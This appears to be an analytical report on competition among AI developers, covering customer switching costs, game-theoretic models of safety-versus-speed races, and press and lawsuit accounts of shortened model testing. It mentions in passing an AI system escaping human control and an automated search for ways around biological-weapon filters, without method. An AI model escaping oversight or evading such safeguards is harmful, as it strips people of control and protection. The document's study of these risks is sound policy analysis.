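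Weak ties can also push developers to hurry. If people change provider when a better model appears, a developer whose model is three months late may lose customers it already has. This differs from Schillace's argument for being first, which assumed that early customers would stay. The threat of switching gives a developer little reason to release a poor model early, because customers are looking for a better one, but it does raise the risk of losing customers with each extra month spent testing a good one.

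### How many customers use more than one product

People who use several assistants can leave any one of them more easily. Zou asked respondents which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, and counted them as dividing their tasks if they named at least two assistants. Of the people who mainly used Claude, 51% divided their tasks, compared with 38% of those who mainly used Gemini. The method misses anyone who puts the same question to two assistants, and it cannot count anyone who uses AI for only one kind of task.

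The survey also shows that many people use an AI product without making it their main one. Over the previous month, 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, but 58% mainly used ChatGPT and 25% mainly used Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, yet it was the first choice for a third of coding tasks. A small developer can therefore attract people for one purpose without persuading them to switch entirely. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited the respondents from an online panel and questioned them only once. The results cannot show whether people who kept to one assistant preferred it or felt unable to leave.

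Among paying consumers, multihoming is common but has declined. Egan and colleagues attribute the decline to the products becoming more alike. Paying for two assistants made sense when one could write code well and the other could search the web. A second subscription adds less when each can do both. If this explanation is right, the decline reflects closer competition. It could still strengthen lock-in later, because people with only one assistant keep all their history there and have no second one ready to use.

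Businesses are increasingly using more than one AI developer. The share of firms on Ramp paying both OpenAI and Anthropic doubled from 8% to 16% in the year to January 2026, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. By May, 52% of the businesses that used either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

However, payments reveal little about how a firm divides its work. Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. The researchers conclude that most were experimenting. Their measure counts models rather than developers, so a firm using two OpenAI models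 counts as multihoming. Azure did not yet offer Anthropic's models during the study, so its records could not show whether a firm using OpenAI's models there also bought Claude elsewhere.

A firm that sends even 5% of its requests to a second supplier can switch more easily than one with no second supplier. It has probably already signed a contract and completed a security review, and its engineers know how the second supplier's model behaves. If the main supplier raises prices or handles a safety problem badly, the firm can expand an existing arrangement instead of starting from nothing.

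### Whether market leaders keep their position

Market shares in business AI have changed quickly, and OpenAI's early lead did not prevent Anthropic from catching up. Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp was below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. In April 2026 it reached 34.4%, overtaking OpenAI's 32.3%. By August, Anthropic had 43.8% and OpenAI 39.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

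It is less clear how many of OpenAI's customers left. Its share fell by more than four percentage points from 36.8% in December 2025, but by August it was above that level again. In February, Ramp argued that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI, because both companies were losing customers at about the same rate. But in May, it reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Businesses may have begun to switch in the spring, or they may have moved most of their work to Anthropic while still paying OpenAI a little.

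Ramp's index cannot settle this because it counts any payment during the month as adoption. It covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), but a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million. Ramp also notes that the index probably undercounts Google, since many firms get Gemini with their office software and don't pay for it separately.

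Software developers appear to move more freely, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the marketplace's traffic in January 2025 and only 23% in July 2026. But total traffic grew about a hundredfold in that time, and the four companies' traffic grew almost fortyfold. Their share could have fallen this far without any existing customers leaving, because new work went elsewhere. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to change models easily, so its figures probably understate how tightly other customers are tied to a product.

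Price differences may also reflect switching costs. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic at an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Taboga sees the premium as partly a payment to avoid the trouble of migrating. That may be right, but a firm with a difficult task could also pay eight times as much for the last 10% of performance, so the premium is only an upper limit on what switching costs could explain.

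Businesses that want to save money often change models without changing developer. Ramp found that growth in usage during the summer of 2026 came mainly from cheaper models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. It estimated that only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used open-source models. Demirer and colleagues had already found that new Sonnet models on OpenRouter took usage mainly from older ones. A developer with a broad range of models can therefore keep a customer who finds its best one too expensive.

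New products also bring in people who had not used AI before. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examined app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to coincide with growth across the category, with little sign that the leading products took users from one another. This finding is compatible with the card data, because people can install a second free app without giving up the first, while a second subscription costs money.

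The economist Jason Furman thinks consumers have done so well because switching is easy. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), he observes that the standard $20 monthly subscription has not risen in three years although the products have improved greatly. Easy switching would keep prices stable, but companies would also keep prices low to attract new customers whom they hoped to lock in, as in the model with two purchases. Prices would be better evidence of how easily customers can switch once fewer new customers were arriving.

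### Whether AI agents will loosen the ties

AI could also make switching easier by handling the migration. Catalini and colleagues discuss the systems that hold companies' payroll, accounts and customer records, which firms rarely replace because someone has to convert the data, reconnect other software and check that nothing has broken. An agent could convert the records, test each connection and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one was stable. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of work to become very cheap because people can readily check the results, such as whether a record arrived or a payment went through. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) makes the optimistic case that agents can free users from closed platforms.

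The same reasoning applies to AI products. An agent could rewrite a company's prompts for a new model, run the existing tests and correct whatever failed. Large migrations already happen when the savings are big enough. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The example shows that a firm built on one developer's model can leave completely, though it does not establish that agents did the work.

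But an agent can move only what it can obtain. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to remain locked in when they cannot export their context or when they rely on other people who refuse to move. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that stored memory and hosted databases can make leaving harder even as the price of using a model falls. Stanford HAI warns that switching costs will rise if a few developers hold most people's stored memory. The companies best able to build detailed user profiles also have the most to lose if users can take those profiles elsewhere.

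A user switching assistants could ask the old one to write down everything it has learned about them, then give the result to the new one. This would recover many of the facts the user stated and some of the model's conclusions, though the contract experiment suggests that a summary can omit the detail that matters later. Companies may also try to stop outside agents from collecting data through their websites. Catalini and colleagues think such bans will be hard to enforce, since an agent can scroll and click much as a person does.

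An agent that makes it easier to leave other services may itself become harder to leave than they were. To move someone's bank account, email and calendar to new providers, it needs access to all three and a good understanding of what that person wants. The agent becomes harder to replace as it accumulates passwords, preferences and unfinished tasks. If people use agents this way, developers will compete to supply the one agent that manages a person's other services, and being first could be worth more than one would expect from how well today's chatbots retain users.

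Current measurements cannot show how strong that tie will be, because Egan and colleagues' data end in April 2026, before most people could have relied on an agent for several years. A better test would compare customers who have memory turned on with those who don't, where both groups joined at the same time and used the product equally often. If those with memory on stayed longer even when a rival offered a better model, memory would be a likely cause, although people who turn it on may have been more loyal from the start.

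Organisations will probably benefit from automated migration before individuals do. A company with a good set of tests can let an agent move its software, then use the tests to check whether the replacement works. A person who has told an assistant about their health and family for three years has no such tests, and may only discover what the new assistant doesn't know when it gives them bad advice.

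## Why rival developers may give up safety for speed

In the earlier illustration, one developer decided whether to test for another month while its rival's plans stayed the same. But the rival faces a similar decision, and each may hurry because it expects the other to. Researchers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own, though all the developers may dislike the result.

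Most of these models describe the race for capability. Many assume that the winner builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most kinds of mental work, and that a badly built AGI could cause a catastrophe. The results apply to an ordinary chatbot release only to the extent that similar conditions hold.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and money and is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the main equations in *Safe Transformative AI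 via a Windfall Clause*.

The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0. If there isn't, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The weaker team can overtake by cutting safety, so the leader cuts its own safety until the weaker team would gain nothing by overtaking. That happens when the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, here 0.4. The weaker team's safety is then 0.2, which makes their scores level. If the weaker team cut safety slightly more, it would win with a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it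 lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also 0.2. The risk of disaster is 60%, although either team could have built the AI safely.

The table averages the risk over all possible capabilities, using the formula that Bova and colleagues give for teams that know one another's position.

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
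|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. A higher *μ* lowers it because differences in skill then outweigh anything a team could gain by abandoning safety.

A less expected result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that risk can rise when teams know more about one another. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the same payoffs lead each of *n* teams to choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the risk is 75%, compared with 83% when they know their positions. Raising *μ* to 2 lowers these risks to 0% and 42%, respectively.

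A small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if the team doesn't know where it stands. But when two teams know they are almost level, each can see that a small cut would decide the race. A team that learns it is far ahead can be more cautious, but this happens too rarely to offset the added risk in close races. This suggests that publishing every developer's test scores could make a race more dangerous. However, the teams in this model choose only once and cannot react to a rival, and the ability to react makes a large difference in later models.

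### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the worst outcome has a value of zero, so a team always has something to gain by winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows AGI to have a negative expected value. Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, each one moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

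Past a critical number of firms, the risk becomes so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the winner expects to lose $20 billion, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $60 billion, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects to lose only $40 billion. The firm would still join if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 70%, because its expected loss would be $55 billion, which is less than the $60 billion it expects to lose by staying out.

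In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that because a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part in the race, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would relieve each of them of pressure it cannot escape by slowing down alone.

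In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of firms and reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when a firm deploys. In a simplified version of the argument, *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *D* is the damage to each firm, and *W* and *L* are the payoffs from winning and losing if there is no catastrophe. Deploying first is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and letting the rival deploy is worth (1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. The *pD* terms cancel, so the difference is (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*). A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter either firm, but it widens the range of conditions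 in which firms deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

The cost of a catastrophe cancels out only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players decide whether to race at all. In that model, no catastrophe occurs if both hold back, so its cost does affect their choice, and mutual restraint becomes stable once that cost exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's argument seems most convincing shortly before a release, when a rival has already decided. Over several years, a developer has more opportunity to influence its rivals.

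### When two firms would both gain by slowing down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can keep adjusting to each other. Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *b*.

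Suppose the firms start level, with capability exactly matching safety knowledge. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, they face no risk and their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*). If both race, profits grow at the full *a* − *b*, but disaster strikes at a constant hazard rate *h*. With a discount rate *r*, and a starting profit of 1 per year, the two plans are worth:

- pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))
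- racing: 1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*))

Pacing is at least as good as racing when *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), whatever the discount rate. If safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and *a* − *b* is 0.10, the threshold is 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster in each year of racing. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10, while racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02, 10 at 0.05 and 7.7 at 0.08.

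Both firms may race even if each would prefer that both slow down. Suppose *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.20, and one firm has a small lead. If it alone slows to speed *g* = 0.5, it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.15, in profit growth. If both slow down, each firm recovers (1 − *g*)*b*, or 0.10, because its rival is improving more slowly, so the net cost is only 0.05. If the firms are level, slowing alone does not reduce the risk, because the rival's capability keeps moving ahead of safety.

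In this example, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing if the hazard is below 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 0.15, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.02. But a leader may keep racing even above the upper threshold if safety knowledge has fallen so far behind that waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

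These thresholds reflect only the firms' lost profits. In the example, the two firms race at a hazard of 0.04, even though ten years of racing would carry a 33% chance of disaster. The public might want them to slow down at a much lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to sustain pacing.

The same paper considers firms that can hide a new model for some time before deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds. With the figures above and a hazard of 0.06, pacing is sustainable only if firms can hide a model for less than about one year. At a hazard of 0.10, it is sustainable even if they can hide a model for almost six years, because the higher hazard also makes cheating more dangerous for the firm that cheats.

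Knowing about a rival's progress lowers the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response discourages each from speeding up. AI developers make many releases and can watch one another's, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. A final race to build one decisive system would be more like the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

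### How much faster rivals might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three developers. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three.

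Gan compares this race with a common rule that gives every developer the same research share, set to maximise their combined payoff.

| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with speed not affecting who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
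| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the importance of a head start so that developers would spend 50% on research. Only the 69 months and the explanation of the difference come from the model. A research share of 0.06% is almost a complete stop, but capability still advances because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually provides a lot of it.

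A developer slows down only if another month of delay removes enough danger. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points to offset the cost of receiving profits later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, since each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The other 7.5 come from the contest, because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize. Gan counts only danger to the other developers as an externality, and including harm to the public would make the externality larger.

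The share of the risk due to each cause depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If Gan first makes developers count all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share is 65%. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger accepts three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance of the prize.

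The contest matters less when the danger is smaller. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality explains more than half. If the full-speed race lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule extends it to 84 months. For races shorter than about 13 months, or chances of catastrophe below about 12%, no value of the head start makes developers choose the assumed 50%. These results support the claim that rivalry can greatly shorten development under conditions that seem plausible, but they cannot show how much it speeds up today's companies.

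### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Most of the pressure in these models comes from a large prize that goes to one developer. The market for AI products hasn't worked that way so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses on Ramp after starting far behind, and many customers pay both. In Gan's baseline, a developer that finishes a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together. If a head start counted for half as much, the same lead would give that developer about a 44% chance. The developers would then spend 8% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's total value to a quarter has almost the same effect.

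Lock-in makes a head start more valuable, so the low retention of paying consumers suggests a weaker race than in Gan's baseline. A developer that releases late can still lose customers, even if nobody wins permanently. AGI might also give its owner a more lasting advantage than chatbots have, for example if it greatly sped up the owner's research.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* questions the simplest two-player models of a safety race on similar grounds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory, which makes small cuts in safety very tempting. In Gan's model, a small lead only somewhat improves a developer's chance of winning, but developers still race when the prize is large enough. A sudden jump from losing to winning therefore makes a race more intense, but developers can race without it.

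The assumption of a shared catastrophe fits some dangers much better than others. A system that escaped human control could ruin every developer, including one that had been careful. Most failures of current products are more limited. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer may face lawsuits and lose customers to a rival, so the loss does not cancel out as it does in Tan's argument. A serious accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, harming careful developers as well as the careless one. And because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, once the possible damage exceeds its assets, a worse accident adds nothing to what its owners stand to lose.

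Safety work does not always slow a developer down or make its product worse. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and more useful. Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that every precaution delays the developer, which describes a month of extra testing better than research that improves reliability. But even safety research that improves a product takes money and computing power that the developer could use for other work. More safety research can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring it down to 4%.

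It is also unclear whether people behave as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and they turned to the unsafe option when they fell behind. Microsoft was also behind in search in 2023. However, participants risk far less than a company does, and they have no safety staff to object.

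### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push companies towards more safety. In many markets, people pay more for a product they consider safe, so a company can win customers by taking more care. Whether this happens depends largely on who suffers the harm and whether customers can foresee it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on accidents and distinguishes harm to a company's customers from harm to outsiders.

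A company whose AI coding agent keeps deleting files will notice and can switch to another, so rivals have a reason to offer a more careful agent. When products are close substitutes, companies may even spend more on safety than is best for society, because part of the return comes from taking one another's customers. When products differ more, a company has less to fear from rivals and may save money by taking less care. But buyers can't compare two assistants' chances of a rare and serious failure as easily as their prices, and the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the best level for society.

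*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this reasoning to a market in which competing companies deploy the same developer's model. For example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors can lead to fines or damage an agency's reputation, and each agency can reduce them by collecting data and training the model further. Fewer errors lower an agency's costs, which helps it take business from its competitors. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

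The size of this effect depends on how similar the products are. On Tsoy's scale, 0 means that the agencies do not compete at all and 1 means that they sell the same thing. At 0.8, and with errors falling in proportion to the amount of safety data, Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies would each choose about 1.3 times the level of safety that maximises their joint profit. With five agencies, each would choose about 1.9 times the corresponding level. But each would invest about a fifth less than if there were only two, because it would sell less and so gain less from reducing errors.

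The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it benefits mainly when deployers pay more for a safer AI model, and bargaining leaves it with only part of that gain. So it may invest too little even when deployers would be better off collectively paying it to do more. Tsoy's main model has only one developer, so it does not cover how several would behave when racing each other. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that deployers bear the cost of accidents.

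Many of the harms that worry critics of AI fall on people who never chose the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image, who may have no dealings with the company whose model produced it. It adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that appears late, affects many people slightly or is difficult to trace. A developer that holds back an image generator to prevent such abuse may lose customers to a rival that releases one, while victims who were never customers cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

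Competition can also reduce safety research that has a large upfront cost. If a market is split equally among four companies instead of two, each has half as many sales to cover the cost of a new testing method. The method may also help rivals who did not pay for it. Trout finds mixed evidence on whether competition has this effect in practice. One study of pollution found more spending on control measures in industries with fewer companies, but later work contradicted it. Other studies have linked financial trouble to less safe products and more workplace injuries. A developer close to running out of money may therefore take less care than a profitable one facing the same rivals.

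The two bodies of research mostly describe different dangers. Competition plausibly gives developers a reason to fix frequent errors that paying customers notice, such as bad code or invented court cases. It gives them much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes or harm to people who aren't customers, and the race models deal mainly with catastrophes. A developer could therefore make its product steadily more reliable in daily use while spending too little on dangers that customers can't observe.

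### Whether racing serves the developer itself

People often compare the AI race to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore raises a side's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other holds back, and from 0 to 2 if the other races.

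They argue that these numbers leave out too much of the danger. Racing alone could produce an AI its maker cannot control, or provoke an attack by a rival that fears domination. It might not bring lasting dominance even if everything went well. If these risks reduced the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a side that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. Racing would remain the better reply to a rival that was certain to race. The choice would then depend on trust, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

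Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about countries, and some of their argument applies less well to companies. A government can negotiate a treaty and threaten a rival that breaks it. A company's investors may replace its managers if it falls behind, and competition law may limit what it can agree with other companies. But companies have more to gain from coming second than the argument about national dominance suggests, because a developer with the second-best model can still earn billions.

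The case for a single developer slowing down also depends on how its rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices improve the outcome in some conditions. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, a convincing promise to move more cautiously should lead competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three developers cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The developer that slowed down would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to roughly 1% under the model's formula.

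## How competition has changed testing and release dates

The race models predict that developers under pressure will give up safety for speed. Checking that prediction requires knowing how long developers test their models and why they release them when they do, and companies publish little about either. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, and it comes from the company, from unnamed testers who spoke to journalists, and from lawsuits.

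### How long developers test

Press reports often compare later models with GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for six months before releasing it in March 2023. But during those months OpenAI was improving the model as well as testing it.

The most detailed account of a rushed launch concerns GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. It comes from *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit brought by Matthew and Maria Raine over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model the next day. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that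 date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

If these claims are true, the launch is a clear case of racing at the expense of safety, because OpenAI moved the date in response to a rival's plans, shortened testing and let an executive overrule the reviewers. But the Raines have no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's plans. They attribute the one-week figure to "reports", and they do not name the employee who said colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. They name two other former employees. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done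 to meet shipping dates. Both described the company's general practice, so their remarks support the allegation without confirming its details.

A one-day lead over Google could hardly have locked in many users. If Altman did move the launch, he may have cared more about press attention than about early customers.

Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, makes the same claim about a single week of testing in *Carrier v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2026. Her complaint uses the same quotation about the launch party, so it adds little independent support. Carrier says ChatGPT's replies to her daughter were appropriate throughout 2024, although GPT-4o had been the default since May, and she blames updates that OpenAI made afterwards. If she is right, the testing of those updates mattered more than the week of testing before launch.

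In its first statement on the Raine case, OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to review the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. The company acknowledged that some safeguards might fail in longer conversations but did not say how long it had tested the model. According to the Raines, Altman had defended iterative deployment at a conference in April 2025, describing it as a way to get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

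That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate o3, then its newest model. People involved in the work complained of less thorough tests and too few resources. They said this was because OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the approach "reckless".

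OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Greater efficiency could explain how OpenAI finished the same tests sooner, but the Financial Times also reported that one kind of test was missing. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These can involve training a model further on relevant material to see how dangerous it could become, which OpenAI had reportedly done only with older, less capable models. The safety report for another new model, o3-mini, included such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that no common standard required this further training and that it described its methods openly.

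A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. Such a test would miss a fault that appears in the last stage of training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

In July 2026, independent organisations that test models before release described similar pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some reported getting days instead of weeks for testing. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said these problems arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly about a short deadline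 may not be invited back, which helps explain why so many of these accounts are anonymous.

| Model and date | Testing time | Kind of evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months, including safety research and refinement | OpenAI's own account | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week instead of months | Allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Carrier v. OpenAI* | First statement on the Raine case did not address testing time |
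| o3, April 2025 | Days | Unnamed people in the Financial Times, retold by The Decoder and City AM | Automation saves time, and the company balances speed with thoroughness |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | Sometimes days instead of weeks, for outside testers | Unnamed testers in Axios | None in the article |

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a consistent series. The first covers a whole programme of safety work, the next two cover evaluation arranged by OpenAI, and the last covers what outsiders were allowed to do. A developer can give outside testers less time without reducing its own testing. The accounts all suggest that testing time fell, but they do not establish by how much, or whether it fell at companies other than OpenAI.

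### Why shorter testing can be as good, or worse

Automation helps testers find faults that take many attempts to uncover. If a dangerous answer appears once in every 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Twenty people who each hold 50 conversations a day would need 30 working days, while an automated system might finish in an afternoon. The automated test would be just as good, provided the software detected the dangerous answer when it appeared.

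Anthropic has some evidence that automation can match people at one kind of testing. It built an automated system to look for ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Between April and September 2026, it compared the system's results with those of its *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses. In October, Anthropic recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of equaling or exceeding the combined findings of all the bounty participants. The company judged its own success, and the result applies to one type of safeguard.

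Testing less often can also give developers time for better tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment every three months. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that schedule led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. The company moved to an assessment every six months, or after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods.

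A developer that releases more often may also need less time to test each model. Testing twelve small updates a year for two weeks each takes as long as testing one new model for 24 weeks. If each update changes little, the developer can reuse most of its safeguards and earlier test results. But many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has examined as a whole.

Quick tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic (2026) explains in a post about its policy that its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. Passing does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the company can no longer use these tests to argue that a model is safe. For better evidence, it supported a trial in which people carried out laboratory work, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

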